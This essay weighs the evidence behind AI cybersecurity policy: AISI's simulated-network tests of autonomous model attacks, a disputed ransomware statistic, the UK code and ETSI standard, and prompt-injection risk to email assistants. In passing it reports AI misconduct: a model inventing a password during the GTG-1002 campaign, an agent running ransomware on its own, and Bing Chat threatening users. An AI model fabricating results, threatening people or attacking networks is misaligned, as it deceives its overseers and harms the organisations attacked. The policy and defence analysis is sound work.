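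The critics showed that the paper had no evidence for its figure, but they didn't show that criminals rarely use AI. Beaumont wrote that he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, and another investigator said the same. Their experience is good evidence that ransomware attacks run by AI were uncommon in 2025. It is much weaker evidence about attacks in which AI only helped, because an investigator examining a locked computer usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the email that let the criminal in.

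Gooding contrasts the paper with two reports based on incident data. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found that criminals were using AI to write phishing emails, clone voices and sort stolen data, but its report did not support a figure above 80 percent. The telecoms company Verizon found that stolen credentials and software vulnerabilities were still the main ways attackers gained access. AI may still have been involved in some of those attacks, for example by writing the message that tricked an employee into giving up a password. The share of ransomware attacks that involve AI remains unknown.

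### How far the figure spread

The working paper dates from April 2025. MIT Sloan then published a blog post headlined "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. A conference summary from MIT CAMS, the cybersecurity programme behind the paper, also linked to it.

The trade press repeated the figure that September. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, assured readers that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and came from comprehensive real-world data. Rosenquist (2025), in a syndicated post titled *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, told security teams to adapt to the new level of risk. These articles show that the figure reached people who work in security, but not how many companies changed their spending because of it.

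In their detailed results, Siegel and colleagues attributed 80.83 percent of attacks to groups that used AI. Headlines described these as attacks that used AI, which is a stronger claim because it is about each incident. The researchers had already made this stronger claim in their subtitle, where they called the attacks "AI-Driven".

After the criticism, MIT Sloan removed the paper and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that the school also gave the blog post a more neutral title. An editor's note on the rewritten article, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense* by Church, says the school removed the article's references to the paper. The article still warns that attackers regularly use AI for malware, phishing and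 deepfakes, but gives no percentage.

Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. Siegel came close to conceding the critics' case with the second point, since the paper had presented a measurement to two decimal places. Without a measurement, the claim that use is increasing also has little support.

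### A simulated attack with a known number of attempts

Controlled tests avoid the problem of unknown totals because the testers count every attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack, from first surveying the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones, so the testers can also measure partial progress.

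In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

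Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. With 3 successes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent, and with 6 it runs from about 26 to 88 percent. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate of 45 percent, chance would produce a gap of at least three successes in about a quarter of comparisons. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts in its first published result. In AISI's May figures, it finished 3 of 10.

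AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", models an industrial control system and gives better evidence of progress between the two checkpoints. The first checkpoint could not complete it, and the later one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

The setting made the attack easier than most real ones. The testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, the usual defensive software was missing, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones.

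A rough calculation shows how much alarms could matter. Suppose that each of the 32 steps has a 5 percent chance of alerting a defender who then stops the attack. A model that finishes 60 percent of the time without defenders would then finish

0.60 × 0.95^32 ≈ 0.12

or about 12 percent of the time. With a 1 percent chance per step, it would still finish about 43 percent of the time. The chances are invented, and real alarms aren't independent of one another, but the result shows why a score from an undefended network doesn't carry over to a defended one.

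The test may also understate what a model can do. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that point. A criminal can pay for more tokens and can look for companies with weak defences instead of attacking one chosen target.

### From capability to actual attacks

AISI's result informs only one factor in the earlier calculation of expected yearly loss, the share of attempts that succeed, and only for undefended networks. The number of attempts depends on who can access the model, how well its safeguards work, and whether criminals have easier ways to make money. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government article from June 2026, cautions that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding of real-world use.

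The GTG-1002 campaign and the AISI test complement each other. The campaign had real targets and people made the key decisions, but outsiders can't check the results. AISI tested attacks without human involvement and scored every attempt, though on an artificial network. Because it scored by milestones, a model couldn't get credit for inventing a password, as the model used in the campaign had done in 2025.

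The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that newer models have gone further, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completing the 32-step simulation. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which puts open models about seven months behind the leading closed ones on this test. AISI noted in July that its simulations still had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

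The Decoder also reports that a full-length attempt costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models differ in how far they get, so a lower price per attempt doesn't necessarily mean a lower price per success. Still, these prices would deter few criminals. Open models also make evidence harder to collect, because a criminal who runs one on a private computer has no provider to notice the misuse or report it.

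Anthropic predicted in 2025 that less experienced groups would be able to carry out attacks like GTG-1002's. The AISI results make this more plausible, but they don't show that such groups have done it. The tests in which agents entered real organisations' systems without permission don't show it either, because no criminal was using the agents.

Some evidence of actual use has come out since. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026*, a successor to the 2025 report, with 37 group labels. The labels suggest that the company now tracks many cases of misuse, though some may not involve hacking. They do not show what a group did or whether it succeeded.

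SoftwareSeni's *AI-powered cybersecurity and the offence-defence arms race*, a vendor's blog post, describes a ransomware case that the security firm Sysdig disclosed in July 2026 under the name JADEPUFFER. After a failed login, an AI agent reportedly worked out the cause and had a working alternative within 31 seconds, without human help. If Sysdig's account is right, the critics' 2025 statement that they had never seen an AI ransomware incident is out of date. SoftwareSeni treats the case as proof that fully autonomous ransomware is "operational today". One case can establish that such an attack has happened, but it doesn't provide the percentage that the MIT paper claimed.

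## A security code written on early evidence: the UK code and the ETSI standard

Governments began writing security rules for AI before most of the evidence in the preceding sections existed. The British government published a voluntary code of practice in January 2025, and ETSI, a European standards body, then based a standard on it. Officials had commissioned several studies beforehand and published them, so anyone can compare the researchers' findings with the code's requirements.

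### From guidelines to a European standard

The code is based on guidelines for secure AI development that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published with its US counterpart in November 2023. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned the guidelines into a draft code of 12 principles and sought comments on it from 15 May to 9 August 2024 through *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. The commissioned studies, collected as the UK government's *Research on the cyber security of AI* (2024), came out on the same day as the draft. People outside government could therefore read the two together, but they could not criticise the research before officials relied on it.

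NCSC's slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, list 12 workshops and 123 responses. DSIT published the final text, *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, on 31 January 2025. A summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), groups the code's 13 principles under five phases of an AI system's life.

| Date | Document | Status |
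|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | NCSC guidelines | Guidance |
| May 2024 | Draft code, 12 principles | Replaced by the final code |
| January 2025 | Code of practice, 13 principles | Voluntary |
| April 2025 | ETSI TS 104 223 | Technical specification, voluntary |
| January 2026 (announced) | ETSI EN 304 223 | European Standard, voluntary |

A technical specification needs only the approval of ETSI's members, while a European Standard must also be approved in a vote of national standards bodies, which must then adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. EN 304 223 therefore has more authority than the British code, although it keeps the same 13 principles and rests largely on the same evidence. Neither ETSI document is law, but a customer can make either binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. In a press release, DSIT (2025) promised to update the code to match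 the ETSI standard.

### What the researchers said about their own evidence

*Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (Garraghan, 2024) lists 45 measures that experts recommend for protecting AI, drawn from 67 publications. Thirty of the publications were academic papers, and nearly all the rest came from companies, governments and joint projects such as OWASP's. Garraghan is a professor at Lancaster University and chief executive of Mindgard, an AI security company.

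Garraghan warned that many of the recommendations come from few sources. OWASP, MITRE, NIST, the NCSC and Google often recommend the same things, and several of them cite one another. In his own list of 45 recommendations, he cites OWASP, MITRE or both for 32, and only a single source for nine.

A measure can also stay on such lists after researchers have found serious faults in it. One of the 45 is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one and is supposed to become harder to fool. Garraghan names four publications that support it, then cites a 2016 paper titled *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Herley's worry that security advice only accumulates seems to apply here.

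Garraghan also looked for attacks on AI systems in actual use, to see which recommendations had worked. He found 23 reported vulnerabilities. Fourteen were proofs of concept, two were exercises by hired or in-house attackers, and seven were what he calls production security incidents. (He writes that less than 30 percent were actual incidents. Seven out of 23 is slightly more.)

| Incident | What happened | Remedy listed |
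|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 2022 | A malicious package with the name of a genuine component copied data from users' machines | Remove the package |
| Chinese tax system | Fraudsters fooled face recognition with bought photographs and took $77 million | None |
| California unemployment benefits | A man fooled an identity check with forged licences; at least $3.4 million lost | None |
| VirusTotal | Altered samples corrupted the classification of ransomware | None |
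| Microsoft's Tay | Users taught a chatbot to produce hate speech | None |
| Clearview AI | A configuration error exposed source code and credentials | None |
| ChatGPT | Users saw the titles of other people's conversations | None |

None of the seven incidents is a clear case of someone attacking a large language model. Garraghan classifies the ChatGPT case as indirect prompt injection, but the BBC report he cites describes it as a bug. The two cases with known financial losses involved identity checks. Garraghan found no published remedy for six of the seven incidents, so they provide almost no evidence of which of the 45 recommendations would have helped. He suspects that companies responded but didn't publish what they did.

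A team at Queen's University Belfast analysed 415 documents: 323 academic papers, 41 from standards organisations, 31 from industry and 20 from governments. The team criticised the academic work for using unrealistic threat models. In 60 percent of the papers the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and in 25 percent the attacker could easily interfere with training. "Unrealistic" is a little strong for generative AI, because anyone can download an open model and study its internals. A bigger problem for generative AI is that most of the academic research concerned image recognition, and the team doubted that those results apply to other uses.

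The team found no test of a defence "in the wild", and no evidence that anyone had deployed the academic solutions. The academic papers contained hardly any advice for practitioners, while the documents from industry, governments and standards bodies based their advice mostly on literature reviews, expert panels and personal observation rather than experiments.

For the UK government's risk assessment, the consultancy Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University reviewed publications up to February 2024 and collected 23 case studies of attacks, some real and some proofs of concept. This list is separate from Garraghan's 23 vulnerabilities, but the two may overlap, so adding them could count some cases twice. In its summary, DSIT gives the number of case studies as 22 and acknowledges that only a few were real attacks.

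The assessors also interviewed two experts and five Grant Thornton clients from insurance, banking and the media. The assessors acknowledged that the scarcity of real cases might have prevented firm conclusions, that their choice of interviewees might have introduced bias, and that some interviewees didn't understand the AI life cycle well enough to judge its vulnerabilities.

### The case for acting in 2024

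DSIT argued that millions of people and organisations already used AI, and that vulnerabilities would become widespread if adoption continued without built-in security. Buyers often didn't know what to ask for. With a code, they would know, and developers could compete on security. DSIT also wanted Britain to influence international standards while other countries were still working out their positions.

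DSIT believed AI needed its own code because it differs from other software. Regulation Tomorrow's *Government publishes new AI cyber security code of practice and implementation guide* (2025) quotes the government's list of differences, which includes data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The evidence for indirect prompt injection in Garraghan's list consisted of demonstrations, but the government's concern proved well founded when Aim Security found EchoLeak the same month the final code came out.

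DSIT's evidence that buyers lacked knowledge came from a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it. Of these, 47 percent had no security practices specifically for AI, and 13 percent weren't sure. Thirty-nine percent said they did not expect particular security features from AI companies, and 33 percent were unsure. The survey covered seven sectors, and DSIT notes that it does not represent British business as a whole.

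These answers show that many businesses hadn't thought about the subject, which is a fair reason to publish guidance, but they are weaker evidence that the businesses were unprotected. Garraghan thought many of the recommendations for AI, particularly those about how an organisation should run itself, were conventional security practice. A company that controls access to its files and checks its suppliers may already follow much of the code without having any practices it would call AI-specific.

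DSIT called its evidence base "comprehensive" and "robust" in the main text of the call for views, but "initial" in an annex. In the annex, it also infers from the overlap between industry and government recommendations that both see security requirements as essential. Garraghan had already warned that these organisations cite one another, so their agreement is weak evidence, as is agreement among the published lists of threats.

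DSIT was more cautious about binding rules, and put off regulation partly because the government first had to understand "the evidence more fully". This is consistent with issuing a voluntary code, since a mistake in voluntary guidance is easier to ignore or correct than a mistake in law. But voluntary codes can lead to binding rules. A 2018 British code for internet-connected consumer devices later became the basis for what DSIT calls the world's first mandatory security requirements for such products.

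### Three principles and their evidence

Most of the principles in the draft are followed by a list of sources in brackets. DSIT describes these lists only as an indication of where the code overlaps with other publications, although they look like references for the claims. Some match Garraghan's lists exactly. The list for Principle 7, on supply chains, consists of the four sources he gives for supply-chain security, and the list for Principle 12, on monitoring, consists of the ten he gives for monitoring use.

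Principle 7 rests mainly on ordinary security practice. The draft told developers to hold their suppliers to the same security requirements they apply to other software components. The reasoning doesn't depend on any property of language models, because a malicious package can steal data whether or not the program that loads it uses AI. A real incident, the PyTorch case, also supports the principle.

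One part of Principle 7 had less support. The draft required developers to validate that training data from public sources would not compromise security. The later Lancaster review noted that developers lack good ways to do this. In the final version, DSIT instead required developers to document aspects of their training data, which they know how to do, although documentation won't stop an attacker.

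Principle 12 combines ordinary practice with laboratory results. Logging a system's inputs and outputs is routine in computer security. The draft also suggested tools that detect anomalous inputs "without knowing what malicious input looks like", and the support for these comes from experiments. Garraghan lists eleven publications that recommend detecting hostile inputs, but the technical study he cites for how to do it is a 2019 paper on preventing model theft. The Belfast review's warning about laboratory tests applies to such work, and in a later retest by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks got past filters for hostile text in most cases. The provision is a recommendation rather than a requirement, which suits the evidence, but a company that relied mainly on such a detector to protect its email assistant would be taking a considerable risk.

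Principle 13, on the end of a system's life, rests mainly on judgement. It covers transferring a model or its training data to someone else and taking a system out of service. DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) gives three reasons for adding it to the draft, none of which is a finding about attacks on discarded models: feedback, the UK's support for a Council of Europe declaration that refers to an OECD definition of the AI life cycle, and a wish to align with other international efforts.

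The principle may still be prudent, but the feedback on it was also thin. DSIT listed the end of life among the themes that fewer than 15 percent of respondents to a question had raised. Forty-eight people gave written suggestions for additions to the code. If DSIT calculated the percentage from that group, at most seven of them raised the end of life.

A reader of the final code would have trouble telling these three cases apart. The copy in the policy database AGORA, *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, has the same eleven source tags after Principle 1 as the draft, and does not show whether a source reports an incident, an experiment or an opinion. All the works in the draft's bibliography are frameworks, guidance or similar documents by organisations, and none is an experimental paper. One is OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT*, a product announcement cited for a principle on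 secure design. The citation may be a mistake, because Garraghan's bibliography has a nearly identical label for OpenAI's framework on preparing for dangerous capabilities.

The number of tags doesn't indicate how well established a measure is either. In the draft, Principle 1, on staff training, had eleven tags, and Principle 10, on communicating with users, had none. Principle 11, on regular security updates, had one, although installing updates is among the best-established measures in computer security.

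The code grades its provisions by how strongly the government wants companies to follow them, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. That grading may depend on cost and practicality as well as evidence. After the consultation, DSIT switched several provisions between "shall" and "should". For example, it made guidance for users a requirement because respondents asked for it, without any new study.

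### What respondents objected to

Of the 116 people and organisations that answered the main question, 80 percent supported the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, 11 percent opposed it and 9 percent didn't know. Support for individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 percent. This is evidence that the code was acceptable to people who chose to respond, many of them security professionals and trade bodies, but it can't show that following the code prevents attacks.

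Some opponents wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory immediately. DSIT replied mainly by citing the level of support for its own plan, and said it would focus on building international agreement. Others saw no need for a new standard when the US, the EU and other standards bodies were already at work. DSIT defended its choice of ETSI by saying that industry has a large role there, the process is usually fast, and the standards are free.

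Respondents also asked for more detail. Only 45 percent thought the draft was detailed enough to improve security, while 32 percent disagreed and 23 percent didn't know. DSIT calls the 45 percent "a majority", which is true only if you exclude those who didn't know. It didn't want the code to be prescriptive, so it declined to add more provisions and commissioned a separate guide. John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the company Kainos, received the commission, according to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. DSIT's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* draws on MITRE ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and three OWASP publications, among others. It gives companies more help in carrying out the principles, but few of its sources come from outside the group of organisations that Garraghan had found citing one another.

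Cost was another concern. Of 65 organisations, 62 percent expected the code to have financial or other effects on them, though very few supplied figures. DSIT answered that the impact of a successful attack outweighs the cost of good security. This compares a cost that a company will certainly pay with a loss that it may never suffer. A measure saves money in a given year only if

cost of the measure < reduction in the chance of an attack succeeding × loss from a successful attack

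Suppose compliance costs £20,000 a year and a successful attack would cost £1 million. To justify their cost, the measures would have to reduce the yearly chance of such an attack by more than two percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible for a bank whose assistant can reach customer accounts, but doubtful for a small firm that uses a chatbot to draft advertisements. Neither the commissioned studies nor the respondents supplied the numbers needed to check this, so DSIT's answer expressed a belief.

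DSIT changed the text in response to objections about the burden. It deleted a requirement to review training material every six months, an interval the draft gave no evidence for. It also rewrote Principle 4, on how people interact with AI systems, partly because some respondents found it too demanding.

DSIT's most questionable concession was on testing. The draft recommended that evaluations include "red teaming or other adversarial testing", in which skilled people try to break the system. Some respondents found the testing provisions too prescriptive, and DSIT noted that there is no agreed international framework for red teaming. The final version scaled the provisions back to security testing by the organisation that runs the system, with a recommendation to use independent testers. This gives companies flexibility, but a static test could count as "security testing", and Nasr and colleagues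 later measured how weak such tests are. DSIT could have asked for adaptive attacks without waiting for a framework.

Some respondents also doubted that they could find people with the skills to apply the code. DSIT pointed to a study of the British market it had commissioned, which found a significant number of firms offering services that match the code. Smaller companies may not be able to afford these services.

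DSIT planned to monitor how many organisations adopt the code and whether it works. Surveys can measure adoption fairly easily. To measure effectiveness, DSIT would need to know how often organisations with and without the code's protections suffer attacks on their AI systems, and the 2024 studies provided no such baseline.

### A binding rule with later dates

The European Union chose to legislate, and Article 15 of its AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must make these systems resilient to outsiders who try to alter their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, providers must also have measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. Providers who break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent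 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

Article 15 is binding, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it covers fewer systems than the British code. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so Article 15 would normally cover software that scores job applicants' CVs, as in David C's example of a hidden instruction. It normally wouldn't cover the email assistant. The British code covers both, but it sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

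The two texts leave out a similar amount of detail. Article 15 does not define an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and the Act leaves much of this to technical standards. A company that follows standards listed in the EU's Official Journal can presume it complies with the requirements they cover. The European Commission asked two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for this purpose, so a company cannot presume compliance just by following ETSI's EN 304 223.

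Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

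## How much confidence policy can draw from early evidence

Officials who write security rules for generative AI have good evidence that attacks can work, but very little about how often they cause losses. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this kind of problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which recommends no particular policy.

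### The case for evidence first

Some researchers and politicians want strong evidence before governments adopt costly rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell criticise this position in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) and quote several versions of it. One is from *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024), which holds that evidence of the risks behind any "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard.

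The best argument for requiring strong evidence before making rules is that mistaken rules are expensive and tend to last. They take security staff away from other problems, and some companies will make a living from helping others comply. Nobody can prove that a security measure is unnecessary (Herley's asymmetry), so a useless one may never go away. A low standard of evidence also lets in bad numbers, such as the withdrawn claim that AI played a part in 80 percent of ransomware attacks.

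Supporters of this position ask for evidence of "marginal risk", the risk that AI adds to what existing technology already allows. For the email assistant, this is how much more likely a company is to lose files because it uses the assistant, given that a criminal could also get them with a stolen password. None of the evidence in the preceding sections measures this.

Supporters of waiting for more evidence also want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect independent researchers, who can break a provider's terms of service just by testing a jailbreak. Some also want governments to agree in advance how to respond if particular evidence appears. People who disagree about whether a harm will occur may still agree on what to do if it does.

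### The case against a high bar

Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence reaching officials isn't a fair sample, because companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down, since opposing lawyers can use the documents in court.

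Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, and a system that has never failed badly can look safer than it is. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. At 95 percent confidence, nine straight successes rule out only failure rates above about 28 percent.

They also warn that industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation. They quote three similar-sounding, unattributed statements: one from a 1965 hearing on tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter about AI regulation. The similarity shows that a demand for evidence can serve an industry's interests, but not that the 2024 letter was wrong. By 1965, large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer, while several of the feared harms from AI have no comparable evidence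 behind them.

The proposal by Casper and colleagues depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation. They argue the opposite for process regulation, because registers, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. By their count, the UK had adopted only one by February 2025, a government institute for AI.

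The proposal's weak point is cost, which they don't estimate. They say the burden would be light because large developers have already promised to do much of this work. That is plausible for the frontier developers whom most of the 15 measures address, but less so for a small firm that builds an assistant on someone else's model. Process rules can also fail to produce evidence, for example if companies file vague reports that nobody reads.

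### Where the two sides differ

The two positions overlap a good deal, since both favour disclosure, monitoring and incident reports. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, also calls on policymakers to establish "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers. Casper and colleagues complained that the 2024 article called for such measures without giving regulators a particular role. That complaint is somewhat weaker now, because supporters of evidence-based policy have since asked for mandatory disclosure.

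The main disagreement is over whether to impose burdensome restrictions while the evidence is incomplete. On the evidence-first view, anyone who proposes a restriction has to show that the risk is real. Casper and colleagues call incomplete evidence a "legitimate (but not necessarily decisive)" argument for delay, which leaves room for restrictions based on strong suspicion, though they don't say how strong.

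The two sides would also interpret a shortage of recorded incidents differently. Someone who wants evidence first might take the small number of recorded prompt injections as a reason to spend money elsewhere. Casper and colleagues would ask who had looked for injections and who had a reason to report them. The second interpretation is safer when nobody has searched, but it becomes an excuse if its supporters won't say what kind of search would change their minds.

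### How climate scientists and intelligence analysts state confidence

Part of this disagreement comes from confusing how likely a harm is with how good the evidence for that estimate is. Two other fields have rules for separating these questions.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tell its authors to rate each finding in steps:

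1. Rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency.
2. Rate the agreement as low, medium or high.
3. If the evidence and agreement allow it, combine them into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high.
4. If the data support a probability, give it in numbers or in words with fixed meanings.
5. Describe in the text how the evidence led to the rating.

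Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of it agree. The overlapping threat lists would count as less robust because they cite one another. When agreement is low and evidence is limited, authors report those two ratings without a level of confidence. They also must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. Because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that members write down their own estimates before discussing them.

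*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203, sets a similar rule for US intelligence agencies. It was issued by ODNI, the office that oversees them. Analysts must explain how likely an event is and, in a separate sentence, how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. They must also separate information from assumptions and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their judgement.

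| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

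Intelligence analysts call an event with a 60 percent probability "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". A security agency that uses such terms has to publish the probability range each one stands for.

The method has had mixed results. In a critical review written in 2019, National Intelligence University (2024) found that the agencies had never settled what a confidence level means, that "moderate" seemed to be the default, and that senior readers found the confidence statements confusing. The review also points out that likelihood and confidence can't vary independently. An analyst can't sensibly say that a country will almost certainly invade tomorrow and also express low confidence in that judgement, because poor evidence can't support near-certainty. The labels are probably less useful than the explanation of the evidence that should go with them.

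### An overconfident claim, rewritten

Someone might conclude from OWASP's 2026 ranking that prompt injection is the biggest security threat to companies that use AI email assistants. That conclusion contains three claims, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers can do it | Robust | High | With practice on the same product, an outsider can make some assistants follow instructions hidden in an email. Confidence is high. |
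| It will happen to a given company this year | Limited | Low | There are too few reports of losses to give a likelihood or a level of confidence. |
| It is the biggest threat | Limited | Low | Practitioners rank it first, but it would miss the top ten on incident records alone. |

The first rating relies on EchoLeak, on the adaptive retest of twelve defences, and on developers' own tests of their 2026 models. This evidence comes from different teams using different methods. The low ratings for the other two claims would rise if companies confirmed thefts of this kind, or if data from decoy assistants showed how many injected emails arrive.

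A company needs the second claim most for its budget, but the IPCC's rules allow an expert to leave it without a probability. ODNI is stricter and tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. But a word from either scale wouldn't help much. The IPCC's "very unlikely" covers both a 0.1 percent chance and a 10 percent chance, while the lowest band on the intelligence scale starts at 1 percent. Many security decisions depend on differences between 0.1 and 10 percent, so even a wide numerical range is more useful than a word.

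### What a company can decide without a good estimate

Suppose a control costs C per year, a successful attack would cost L, the chance of one in a year is p, and the control prevents a share e of such losses. The expected saving is p × L × e, so the control is worth buying if

p > C / (L × e)

The figures in this example are invented. The loss is £1 million, the control prevents half of such losses, and p is between 0.1 and 10 percent. The table shows the yearly gain or loss from buying the control at each end of that range.

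| Cost per year | Break-even probability | Result if p is 0.1% | Result if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | 0.4% | −£1,500 | +£48,000 |
| £10,000 | 2% | −£9,500 | +£40,000 |
| £40,000 | 8% | −£39,500 | +£10,000 |

All three break-even points fall inside the range, so the company can't be certain about any of the controls, but it can still make sensible decisions about two of them. It should buy the £2,000 control, because buying it might waste £1,500, while going without it might cost a net £48,000 in expected losses. The £40,000 control can wait, because buying it might waste £39,500, while going without it might cost a net £10,000. Across the whole range, a control is worth buying if it costs less than £500 a year and not worth buying if it costs more than £50,000.

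To find out what a better estimate would be worth, the company has to decide how plausible the different values of p are. Suppose it considers a value between 0.1 and 1 percent as plausible as one between 1 and 10 percent, and spreads the chances evenly in the same way within those ranges. The average value of p is then

(0.10 − 0.001) / ln(100) ≈ 0.0215

or about 2.15 percent, and the average saving from a control is about £10,750 a year. That confirms the decisions to buy the cheapest control and leave the dearest.

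An exact estimate of the probability would be worth the average amount it saved the company by correcting wrong decisions. That is about £280 a year for the £2,000 control and £230 for the £40,000 control, because the company would rarely change its mind, or would gain little when it did. For the £10,000 control it is about £4,400, because that control only just pays for itself on average and there is a 65 percent chance that the true probability is below its break-even point.

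Better evidence is therefore worth most for measures whose costs and benefits are close, and it is worth far more to a whole economy than to any one company. If 10,000 companies faced the choice about the £10,000 control and shared the same risk, an exact estimate would be worth about £44 million a year to them together, but no single company would pay more than £4,400 for it. This is a strong argument for governments to collect the data or require companies to supply it.

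The calculation is just as sensitive to the control's effectiveness. If attackers adapt and reduce that effectiveness from 50 to 5 percent, the three break-even probabilities rise to 4, 20 and 80 percent, and only the cheapest control could still be worth buying. A company that estimates effectiveness from a static test may overestimate it without noticing.

### Rules that can rest on weak evidence

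The same reasoning applies to a regulator, who chooses for many companies at once. A rule needs less evidence if it is cheap, because less money is wasted if the threat turns out to be rare. It also needs less evidence if companies can undo it. A one-year trial of the £40,000 control loses at most £39,500, whereas a five-year commitment could lose £197,500.

It takes less evidence about each threat to justify a measure that works against many. Suppose that tighter limits on which files each account can open cost £40,000 a year and halve the expected losses from both stolen passwords and injections. If the yearly chance of a £1 million loss through a stolen password were 9 percent, the limits would save an expected £45,000 a year on that threat alone. They would therefore be worth the money even if the company never received an injected email.

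Weak evidence is enough to justify some rules, such as giving an agent no more access than its task needs, logging what it does, and recording where models and data came from. Most of these were good practice before language models existed. Weak evidence also justifies requiring human approval for payments or deletions if they are rare, but if an agent makes hundreds of small purchases a day, approving each one could take considerable time.

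Numerical thresholds need much stronger evidence. If a regulator required assistants to resist 99 percent of injection attempts, the same assistant could pass or fail depending on the attackers, the number of attempts and the model version.

A security certificate describes a system at one moment, but buyers may rely on it after the developer has changed the model, and may drop other precautions because of it. Certification should wait until there is a test whose results predict how well a system resists new attackers. Nobody has yet shown that a test can do this for prompt injection.

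A ban on assistants that read outside email would stop this route of attack, but companies would lose most of what they bought the assistants for. A regulator would need reasonable estimates of p and L to know whether the ban was worth it.

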